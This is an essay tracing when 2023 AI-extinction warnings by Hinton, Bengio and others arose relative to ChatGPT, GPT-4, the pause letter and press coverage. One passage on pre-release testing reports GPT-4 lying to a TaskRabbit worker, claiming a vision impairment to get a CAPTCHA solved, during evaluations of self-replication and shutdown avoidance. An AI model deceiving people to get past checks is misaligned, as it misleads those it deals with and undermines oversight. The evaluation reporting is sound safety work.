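# Timing of the 2023 AI risk statements: how they line up with model releases, open letters and news coverage

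## The question and the calendar of 2023

Between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2023, many well-known researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that the technology might cause a catastrophe, and a number of them meant human extinction. Some had never said so before, and several gave a probability. OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Six months later, on 30 May 2023, a research charity published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; the heads of two rival companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, their field's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that chatbots like ChatGPT run on.

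It is disputed why people who had spent decades building AI began to talk this way within the same few months. The new models' abilities may have alarmed them, or they may have influenced one another. Dates may help decide between these explanations, since a cause has to come before its effect. The record of 2023 has many dates, but some are less certain than they look, so the first step is to establish the ones that matter.

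### The anchor events

An *anchor event* is a dated model release, open letter or news story used as a reference point for the timing of a statement. Seven are enough to cover 2023.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 |
| Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 |
| The Future of Life Institute's pause letter | dated 22 March 2023; in the press from 29 March 2023 |
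| The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google | 1 May 2023 |
| The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | 30 May 2023 |
| The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a minor release at first. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview" to collect feedback, and had fine-tuned it from a model that finished training in early 2022, so the underlying system was most of a year old at launch. Altman announced it that day in a short thread. Willison (2025), who reprinted the thread on the third anniversary, recalls that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Forbes that nobody inside the company was especially taken with the product. The public adopted it quickly. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January. ITIF's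 *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) also draws on UBS figures, which put ChatGPT at 57 million users by the end of December and show that TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its ChatGPT estimates on web-traffic data, but even if the 100 million figure were off by a third, ChatGPT would still have grown much faster than either.

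Microsoft (2023) then added a chat function to its search engine, Bing, and said it ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. Microsoft's index of Bing announcements dates the launch post to 7 February. Most people had to join a waiting list. By the end of the month, the chatbot had told a technology journalist to leave his wife (Murray, 2023).

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March, five weeks after Bing, and Capelouto (2023) reported it the same day in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. OpenAI labelled that version gpt-4-0314. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the model scored at around the top tenth of candidates in a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored at around the bottom tenth, and the company had spent six months adjusting it before release. Some people had therefore used it long before 14 March.

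The *pause letter* is the one anchor event with two dates. In this open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asks every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but readers' responses begin a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to it on an internet forum at 04:04 on 29 March (if the forum's clock ran on universal time, that was just after midnight in New York and still the evening of the 28th in California). The technology site The Verge tweeted its story on the 29th, in a post reproduced by the news blog Joe.My.God. (2023). Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) says that Bengio, who founded that Quebec research institute, also co-signed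 on the 29th. People other than the organisers and early signatories therefore apparently first saw the letter on 29 March or the night before. By 31 March, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 30,000 signatures and coverage in the Financial Times, Wired and the New York Times.

The last three dates are easier to establish. Carmona (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a bibliographic note at Mexico's national university, lists Cade Metz's New York Times article on Hinton under 1 May. Hinton responded on Twitter the same day. In his tweet, reprinted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he denied that he had left in order to criticise the company and wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. The *extinction statement*,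 a single sentence, was released on 30 May with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Two UK government documents date the summit in their titles and text. *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries present agreed a declaration on the first of the two days, and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the text.

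### Numbers, shifts and three kinds of date

A *probability statement* is a public claim that gives a number for the chance of an AI catastrophe. People in the field call a person's number their *p(doom)*, but they disagree about what it measures. One speaker's 10 per cent may refer to extinction by the end of the century, and another's to any lasting loss of human control within thirty years. A *position shift* is a public change in how serious, or how near, a person thinks AI risk is. Someone who used to dismiss the subject and now signs a letter about it has shifted position, even without giving a number. Someone who has said 20 per cent since 2015 and repeats it in 2023 has made a probability statement but has not shifted position.

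Both kinds of statement have a *belief date*, when the person came to hold the view; a *speaking date*, when they said it; and a *publication date*, when the public could read or hear it. Suppose a professor of computer science gives ChatGPT her own exam questions in January 2023. She had expected machines to fail them for another decade, and by the end of the month she has concluded that the danger is nearer than she thought. On 10 April she records a podcast, and when the host asks for her p(doom), she gives a figure for the first time, 10 per cent. The episode comes out on 4 May, three days after the Hinton story. She recorded it three weeks before that story ran, and had changed her mind before GPT-4 was released to the public, but a reader who has only the publication date may well assume that Hinton emboldened her to speak. The only evidence for the January date, however, is her own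 memory.

The example also contains two kinds of trigger. An *evidence trigger* is new information about what AI systems can do that leads someone to speak. The exam questions come close to being one, because they changed her mind. A *social trigger* is something other people do that leads someone to speak, such as making their own statements, asking for a signature, asking a question as a journalist or drawing press attention to the subject. The podcast host supplied a social trigger, and there would have been no number without him.

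The same problem appears in real reporting on Hinton. *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* (Shai, 2023) quoted the Times article on the day it appeared. In the quoted passage, Metz says his long interview with Hinton took place "last week", which puts it in late April. The German broadcaster DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* dates the interview to Monday, 1 May. DW also quotes Hinton as warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", words that appear in the first sentence of the pause letter. Either Hinton was echoing the letter or DW mixed up the two texts, and someone tracing influence through quotations would reach opposite conclusions depending on which it was.

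### Two explanations

On one account, people spoke out because the models surprised them. The pause letter's drafters argue this way. They assert that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cite two papers on GPT-4, both new that month. The works they cite on the risks are much older. Of the twelve, eleven date from 2022 or before, and the oldest is a 2016 edition of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The arguments for worry were therefore already in print when ChatGPT arrived, but on this account no machine had yet made them feel urgent. Individual signatories gave similar reasons. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray that systems like GPT-4 seemed to be rapidly approaching general intelligence. His colleague Padhraic Smyth signed because researchers know exactly how to build these models but still lack the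 tools to work out what the finished ones can do.

The other account also starts from the fact that the arguments were already old, but supposes that people spoke because others had spoken, because someone asked them to, or because a view that would once have somewhat harmed their professional standing had become acceptable. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a fierce critic of the extinction warnings, set out a version of this in *2023*, Techdirt's look back at the year. In her telling, the turning point was New York Times columnist Kevin Roose's story about his unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot, which told him to leave his wife. Newspapers then competed for ever more alarming headlines, and two well-funded organisations supplied the open letters. She gives a sequence of events and a list of funders but no testimony from signatories about why they signed, and the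 same sequence would be expected if the models had frightened people. She does make one claim directly about motive, that many who signed the pause letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted attention for other worries.

Murray's interviews offer some support for that. Baldi doubted that a worldwide pause was feasible but thought the letter useful for raising awareness. Sameer Singh, another Irvine computer scientist, believed that the spread of these models could have catastrophic consequences but declined to sign, because the letter dwelt on the wrong dangers and lacked a concrete plan. Whether someone signed is therefore only a rough guide to what they believed. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the second letter, was open about the social side of what it was doing. It told journalists that its statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", and cited a poll in which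 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

The social account need not imply that anyone was insincere. Other people's example may affect only the timing of a statement, as when a researcher who has worried in private for years finds that it is now possible to say so. It may also change what the researcher believes. In an *information cascade*, a term from economics, people follow earlier speakers because those speakers' choices outweigh their own private evidence. After the first few speakers, each new one adds almost no evidence, however eminent they are. If many researchers had instead each tried GPT-4 and independently reached the same alarming conclusion, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. The release would then be a *common cause*, an event that moves many people separately and so makes them look as if they had influenced each other.

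Both accounts predict that statements will cluster in the spring of 2023, so the cluster by itself favours neither. The anchor events are also close together. The press covered the pause letter 15 days after GPT-4 was released, and Weiss-Blatt, who uses the date on the letter, would put the gap at eight days. From that press coverage until 30 May, neighbouring anchor events are never more than 33 days apart. Anyone who first spoke out in April could already have used GPT-4 and read that Bengio wanted a pause. Even someone who reacted to GPT-4 alone might need a few weeks to think it over, agree to an interview and wait for it to appear, so the statement could be published after the next event on the list.

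Some events do not fit neatly into either category. Roose's article reported how a model behaved, and it may have been the best evidence available to readers still on Microsoft's waiting list, but it was also a press sensation. The pause letter was clearly a social event, but its central demand used GPT-4 as the benchmark, so it could not have taken that form before the model's release on 14 March.

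The order of events is not enough to tell the explanations apart. Other relevant evidence includes who had used the models before their public release, what Hinton, Bengio and others have said about when they changed their minds, and how the organisers of the two letters collected signatures. The circumstances in which people gave their risk estimates also matter, since some volunteered a figure and others gave one because a podcast host asked. So does the timing of press coverage, which may have risen before or after the statements. Surveys and forecasts from before November 2022 provide a baseline, because a researcher who had already said in a survey that extinction was a real possibility cannot have got the idea from GPT-4 or either letter.

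## What the models showed, and who had seen them early

Whether a model could have prompted a statement depends on when the speaker first saw what it could do and on what was new about the release. ChatGPT drew many users, but it mainly gave more people access to abilities that earlier systems already had. GPT-4 was a clear gain in ability, and some people saw it months before the public did. Members of the public began using it through Bing five weeks before OpenAI announced it, without being sure what it was.

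### PaLM and ChatGPT

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT came out. PaLM is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of text, and it had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests. After being shown eight maths problems with the reasoning written out step by step, it also solved 58 per cent of new problems from GSM8K, a set of thousands of grade-school questions. The previous best, 55 per cent, came from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on 7,500 problems and could use a calculator. Children aged nine to twelve average about 60 per cent. PaLM could also explain jokes that, according to Google, did not appear anywhere on the web.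 Hinton, who worked at Google, later mentioned this ability when he described how his views had changed.

Outsiders could read about all this but not test it. Google chose which jokes to publish, so a sceptic could not find out how often the model got one wrong. WIRED's story on the pause letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, attributes Google's reluctance to release its language models before 2023 to ethical concerns. By the time WIRED updated the story on 29 March 2023, nearly a year after Google announced PaLM, the company was offering the model to developers through an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

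ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, as Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later listed test scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the best competing models. PaLM was the best competitor on several tests, so a rough comparison is possible. In the table below, PaLM's GSM8K score comes from Google's announcement and the other figures are from OpenAI.

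| Test | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 58% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 85.1% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, scored out of 100) | 70.8 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 26.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

Small differences mean little here, because the companies gave their models different numbers of worked examples. OpenAI had also included some of GSM8K's practice questions in GPT-4's training data, which probably raised its score on that test. Even so, GPT-3.5 did no better than PaLM on any of the first four tests, and clearly beat it only at programming. Someone who had followed the published results through 2022 would have learned fairly little from ChatGPT about what language models could do.

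ChatGPT let people put their own questions to a language model for free. That can be better evidence than a published score, since users choose the questions and see the failures as well as the successes. Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared, although PaLM's results were already public.

Early tests by outsiders had mixed results. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) gave a GPT model the multiple-choice part of the exam that American lawyers must pass. The model did not reach a passing score overall, but when its first choice was wrong, its second was often right. If either choice counted, it beat the reported averages in five of the seven subject areas. A careful reader could have concluded in December that a somewhat better model would pass.

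### The Bing chatbot and GPT-4

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 without naming the OpenAI model inside. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI's 'next-generation' AI model is behind Microsoft's new search*, reposted part of a TechCrunch article about the model. According to Neowin (2023), the only name Microsoft used in those weeks was its own, Prometheus. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had been using an early version of GPT-4. Many people had assumed this, according to GeekWire. By 16 March there was almost no wait to join, Morris (2023) reported for Fortune in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*.

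Mehdi's confirmation means that GPT-4 could have influenced statements made before its official release. Suppose a researcher gave a worried interview on 1 March 2023, 13 days before the release. If she got through Bing's waiting list in February, she had already used GPT-4, whether or not she had guessed what it was. Her evidence would have been conversations rather than test scores, like the best-known evidence about Bing, Roose's conversation with the chatbot.

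When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on many exams written for people, and estimated where each model would have ranked among human candidates. It also rescored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th | about 90th |
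| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| US biology olympiad, semi-final | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school maths) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| GRE Writing (graduate admission) | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

People shared these results quickly. By the day after the release, a user called Lizka had posted OpenAI's chart of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members worry about risks from AI. The bar exam result was the one people quoted, and it has held up least well. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it fell to the 15th percentile of the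 qualified lawyers. Anyone alarmed in March 2023 by a machine scoring in the top tenth of lawyers was therefore reacting to a figure that depended heavily on the comparison group.

*GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023), an independent comparison from April, tested both models on the 2021 exam for trainee plastic surgeons in the United States. GPT-3.5 got 51 per cent of the questions right, which put it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. GPT-4 got 78 per cent, which put it at the 97th. Percentiles can exaggerate a difference when candidates' marks bunch together, but 27 percentage points is still a large improvement.

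In the spring of 2023, these scores were the strongest evidence that anyone outside the laboratories had. The leading models of 2026 are so much more capable that grade-school maths and bar exams no longer distinguish between them.

### Who used GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model, dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model and look for flaws, a practice called red teaming. It engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. After six months of safety work, OpenAI ran its own tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its public release.

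OpenAI thanked the outside testers by name in its technical report. They include the entrepreneur Nathan Labenz, the chemist Andrew White, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the charity that published the extinction statement.

OpenAI's staff had evidence before August. Shortly after the training run began, they predicted GPT-4's final *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, by fitting a curve to the results of models that used thousands of times less computing power. The prediction was very accurate. Before training ended, staff also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of the HumanEval programming problems. OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to forecast, and a low loss does not translate directly into a bar exam score, so staff could expect a much stronger model without knowing exactly what it would be able to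 do.

Outside testers also saw a different model from the one released to the public. An early version of GPT-4 gave a tester steps for making a dangerous chemical at home, while the launch version refused. But the launch version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, had early access to several versions but not to the final one. Its team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. In one of those tests, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. Tests like these could have left a tester either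 more or less worried.

OpenAI chose its testers for their earlier work on particular risks, and acknowledged that this probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Some testers were worried about AI long before they used GPT-4, so their early access shows when they got their evidence about this model, but little about when they first became concerned.

Microsoft's researchers also had the model early. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the company's machine learning foundations group, appeared that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), whose host said that some people at Microsoft had been given access "in recent months". Bubeck and his colleagues published their experiments in March as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that an early version of GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence,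 meaning a system with broad abilities at about the human level. The pause letter cites two papers on GPT-4, this one and OpenAI's technical report. The letter's newest evidence therefore came from people who had used the model before its release, and most readers could not check the early version that the Microsoft team described.

The dates for all four systems are as follows.

| System | First known use, inside or outside the company | Public release |
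|---|---|---|
| PaLM | By 4 April 2022, at Google | By 29 March 2023, to developers through an API |
| ChatGPT | Its underlying model finished training in early 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| Bing chatbot | Before February 2023, at Microsoft | 7 February 2023, with a waiting list; open to almost everyone by 16 March |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended and OpenAI began recruiting testers | 14 March 2023 |

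Public releases made progress look faster than it was. GPT-4 finished training roughly half a year after the model behind ChatGPT, but the public got access to them only 104 days apart, or 69 days for anyone who used GPT-4 through the Bing preview on its first day. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who signed the pause letter, complained in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* that people had barely had time to explore ChatGPT before GPT-4 replaced it. Stone also said he was not personally worried about existential dangers, so the speed of the releases could persuade even someone who did not fear extinction to sign.

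### How an earlier date changes the lag

Hendrycks is a useful test case because he tested GPT-4 and helped found the organisation that published the extinction statement. The statement came out 77 days after GPT-4's public release on 14 March 2023. In between, the pause letter was published and news broke that Hinton had left Google, and those events may have influenced the statement as much as the model did.

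OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022. If Hendrycks got private access to GPT-4 that month, he had his evidence 272 to 302 days before the statement. He would have used the model before ChatGPT and the pause letter came out, and while Hinton was still at Google, so neither the letter nor Hinton's departure could have given him his first reason to think that models were becoming dangerous. He may have started later, so the true figure is somewhere between 77 and 302 days.

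The longer lag also raises a problem for the evidence account. If GPT-4 alone had moved Hendrycks to speak, nine or ten months would be a long time to wait. Something else must then explain the May timing, such as the attention ChatGPT had drawn to the subject or a new willingness among eminent people to sign. Private access can help explain why someone held a view, but not when they announced it. In this case it may not even explain the view, since Hendrycks had set up an AI safety charity and was presumably already worried about AI.

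### Three groups, three calendars

Lab staff and outside testers had the earliest evidence. Google employees had some by April 2022, and people at OpenAI, or testing on its behalf, had the strongest evidence from about August that year. If the models' abilities drove this group's statements, its members should have shown some sign of worry in the second half of 2022, perhaps in private messages or in remarks that named no model. If their statements all came in April and May 2023, the timing would need a further explanation.

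Academics who first used the systems when the public did saw them later, between 30 November 2022 and 14 March 2023. Each release started a public discussion, so it is hard to find a period when these academics had evidence that others were not already discussing. They are also hard to separate from the early testers, because several testers held university posts and any academic could have read Google's PaLM results in April 2022. A researcher's own account of which system they used, and when, is therefore more informative than their job title. WIRED interviewed an engineer at a large technology company who had used GPT-4 only since its release and had signed the pause letter within about two weeks, so the public release date is the correct one for him.

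People who learned about the models from the press got their evidence last, and usually secondhand. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told reporters that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, a claim that Techdirt recalls met with scepticism. Coverage grew fast after ChatGPT's release. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) counted 748 headlines about AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023 across 100 large outlets, most of them American or European. Most readers of those stories had not tried Bing's chatbot, and none of them could have seen an exam score for GPT-4 before the middle of March. They saw the conversations and expert opinions that journalists chose to report. For this group an evidence trigger and a social trigger often arrived in the same article, so we cannot tell from its publication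 date which of the two had the effect.

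## When Hinton, Bengio and others say they changed their minds

Release and publication dates are on record, but the date when someone changed their mind usually has to come from that person. Hinton and Bengio have each given several accounts, some within weeks of the change and one of Bengio's three years later, and the accounts do not always agree. Hinton's remarks to an American television reporter are the best place to start, because he made them while he still worked at Google and before anyone was asking him why he had changed his mind.

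### The CBS interview

CBS reporter Brook Silva-Braga asked Hinton whether he worried that AI might take off before people were ready, and Hinton said he did, a bit. Until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 or less. He would not rule out five years, though he would have a few years earlier. When Silva-Braga later asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Hinton laughed, put it somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and then said it was "not inconceivable". Much of his worry was political. He thought Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons as soon as he had them, and he doubted that everyone would be sensible enough for AI to develop safely.

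Hinton changed his position without giving a probability. He used the phrase that news articles picked up after the journalist, Silva-Braga, asked him about extinction. He offered the shorter forecast himself, in answer to a vaguer question.

CBS (2023) gives the air date as 25 March, but the interview was probably recorded on 1 March. That date rests on a description of the video reposted by Lifeboat Foundation, which says Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton that day at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. A Fox report placed the interview in the week it aired, and *“Godfather of artificial intelligence” leaves Google*, apparently a repost of a CBS story from the start of May, has Hinton talking to the network in late March. Both could have taken the date from the broadcast. University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023), published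 on 28 March, says only that CBS "recently spoke" to him, which fits either date. The 1 March date is more credible because someone working backwards from the broadcast would have had no reason to arrive at it or to name the building.

If Hinton spoke on 1 March, it was 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and 28 days before the pause letter reached the press, so neither the release nor the published letter can have prompted his remarks. Even if Fox's date is right, the published letter can't have prompted them, because CBS aired the interview four days before the letter became public. The recording date therefore affects only whether he could have been responding to GPT-4's release.

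Hinton could still have encountered GPT-4 before its release, either through the Bing preview or through his former student Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton said that spring that he talked to Sutskever regularly. He does not mention any early encounter with GPT-4 in the accounts discussed below.

ChatGPT remains a possible cause. It had been public for 91 days, Roose had published his conversation with Bing's chatbot, and AI headlines in Karanouh's newspaper sample had more than tripled between December and February. CBS introduced the interview by saying that chatbots like ChatGPT had brought Hinton's work to widespread attention. ChatGPT probably explains why a television reporter wanted to interview Hinton, whether or not it changed his opinions.

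### What Hinton says changed his mind

Hinton began explaining his change of mind in late April, and he has credited several things. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) describes meeting him at his London home for the Spectator on 1 May, ten minutes after the New York Times had announced his departure from Google. Asked what had changed, Hinton named PaLM's ability to explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said, and he had concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence than human intelligence and might replace it. Google had published PaLM's joke explanations on 4 April 2022, so Hinton could have seen them almost eleven months before he spoke to CBS.

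In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile from November, Rothman (2023) tells a similar story about ChatGPT and a different joke. The more Hinton used ChatGPT, Rothman writes, the more uneasy he got. When someone from Fox News asked him for an interview, he tried out one-line replies and arrived at "Fox News is an oxy moron." He then asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first answered that the sentence called Fox News fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the network was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. He had written the joke himself, so an explanation of it was unlikely to be in ChatGPT's training data. Unlike the readers of Google's announcement, he could also see every answer, not only the good ones.

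Hinton's argument that a program might be better than a brain came from his own research. In his last years at Google, he worked on computer chips that would learn more as brains do, and he described the work to Rothman in a passage that Scanlan annotated for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard. An ordinary neural network stores the strengths of its connections as numbers, so any suitable computer can load them and run the same network. In the chips Hinton had in mind, as in a brain, the strengths would be physical properties of the hardware. These chips would use about 30 watts instead of a megawatt, but nobody could copy what one had learned onto another. Each would have "to go to school", as he put it, and what it learned would be lost when it stopped working.

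Digital networks use far more power, but copies of one network can each learn something different and then combine what they learned. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton made this point at a conference two days after the New York Times story. Hinton said that if he learned a lot of quantum mechanics, teaching it to a listener would be a long and painful process, but when one copy of a model learns something, all the others know it.

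According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, Hinton also told MIT Technology Review that language models had at most a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in the brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the machines might therefore have a better learning algorithm than people. That does not quite follow, since a language model may know more only because it trains on far more text than anyone could read. Hinton's reply was that once a model is trained, it can learn a new task from a few examples, and people no longer learn faster than it does.

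Later in 2023 Hinton gave these reasons together. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* covers a seminar at which he described PaLM's joke first and the sharing of knowledge second, and said of the sharing, "That was the moment I realised that we were history". The University of Toronto's account of a public lecture he gave there lists ChatGPT, PaLM and the ease of copying digital systems. Time magazine's profile of him described the change as a "slow eureka moment" that took place over February 2023.

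| Hinton's account | What changed his mind | When |
|---|---|---|
| CBS interview, probably 1 March 2023 | No cause given in his answer about timing | After "quite recently" |
| New York Times, late April 2023 | Larger systems at Google and OpenAI | 2022 |
| Lazarus, 1 May 2023 | PaLM explaining a joke | After 49 of his 50 years in the field |
| AI Business, early May 2023 | Large language models, above all GPT-4 | "Suddenly", with no date |
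| Rothman, November 2023 | Using ChatGPT | After 30 November 2022 |
| Time's profile | A gradual realisation | February 2023 |

Most of this evidence fits together if Hinton changed his mind in several steps. PaLM could have unsettled him in 2022, while he was still trying to make brain-like hardware work. ChatGPT then gave him something to experiment on over the winter, and by February he had stopped believing that the brain-like approach was better. He told Lazarus on 1 May that he had been unable to sleep for months, which also points to the winter. On this reading, his beliefs changed over a period that began no earlier than PaLM and ended before the CBS interview.

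Hinton had already brought his forecast forward when he spoke to CBS. If that interview took place on 1 March, before GPT-4 came out, the release can only have strengthened a view he held. But AI Business reported that the new language models, and GPT-4 especially, had made him realise how smart machines could get. Perhaps he mentioned GPT-4 in May because it was the best system available at the time.

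Hinton also gave two versions of his old forecast. He told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. About eight weeks later he told the New York Times that he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The second version makes his change of mind look larger. The difference proves little, though, because both are loose spoken estimates and the New York Times may have asked about machines smarter than people, not just as capable.

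### Leaving Google, and the letter he did not sign

CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reported on 1 May that Hinton had left Google the week before. It is less clear when he gave notice. In the New York Times article that Carmona lists under 1 May, Metz wrote that Hinton had notified Google "last month", meaning April, and had spoken on the Thursday to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives March but cites the same article, so it may have miscounted. The month matters a little because Hinton gave notice after the pause letter if it was April, but probably before it if it was March. In either case, he would have done so after the CBS recording.

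Hinton has given two reasons for not signing the pause letter. Metz reported that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. He told Rothman that there was no point, since "China's not going to stop developing it for six months", and had already told Lazarus much the same on 1 May. The two reasons are compatible, but only the second implies that he disagreed with the letter's main demand, however worried he was. If he had kept quiet only out of loyalty to his employer, he might have agreed with the letter. Neither reason applied to the extinction statement of 30 May, because he had left Google and the statement did not ask for a pause. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed him among the signatories.

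He also told Lazarus that his reasons for leaving Google were complicated. At 75 he found technical work harder. He also wanted to praise Google, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He added that even when a company does not tell its staff what to say, "there's inevitable self-censorship".

It is hard to compare what Hinton said in March with what he said in May. He told CBS in March that extinction was "not inconceivable", and told Lazarus in May that there was now a "significant chance" of it. In the two months between, OpenAI had released GPT-4, the pause letter had drawn tens of thousands of signatures, and Hinton had resigned. He may have grown more worried, or he may have been saying more freely what he already thought in March.

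### Bengio's winter and spring

Bengio has written about his own change at greater length in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023. He recalls reading and assessing a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio followed the argument intellectually and it made him more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on balance on a good path. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he could not feel threatened by them.

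When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had not expected a machine to master language so soon, and ChatGPT could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was then visibly better at what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He suspected that its makers had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and more or better data.

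Bengio's own research added to his concern. He had argued in papers that language models lacked some ingredient needed for system 2 reasoning, and he had spent more than two years working on a training method that might supply it. If scale alone was closing part of the gap and his method might close the rest, his old estimate of "decades to centuries" was far too long. He changed it to 5 to 20 years, at 90 per cent confidence. Few other people could have reasoned this way, because the argument depended on how promising he thought his own unfinished work was.

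Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March, after advising on its drafting. His first explanation came about a week later in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, which quotes him as saying that progress had accelerated unexpectedly, that his opinion had changed, and that "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He also told WNYC Studios that he signed because the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had risen so quickly. A year before the letter, in spring 2022, Google had just announced PaLM. Its published results shocked Hinton but apparently did not change Bengio's mind, so he changed it at some point in the following twelve months.

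Bengio's views were still changing when he signed the letter. In the August essay he writes that his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring. At the time of the letter he was thinking largely about people misusing language models to harm democracy, public safety or national security. He says he read more about AI safety afterwards and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. In early May, AI Business quoted him as saying that he had heard no solid argument against risks as large as those Hinton feared, but also that excessive fear could be paralysing. Its reporter took this as partial disagreement with Hinton. By late August he told Time that the situation "looks desperate for humanity".

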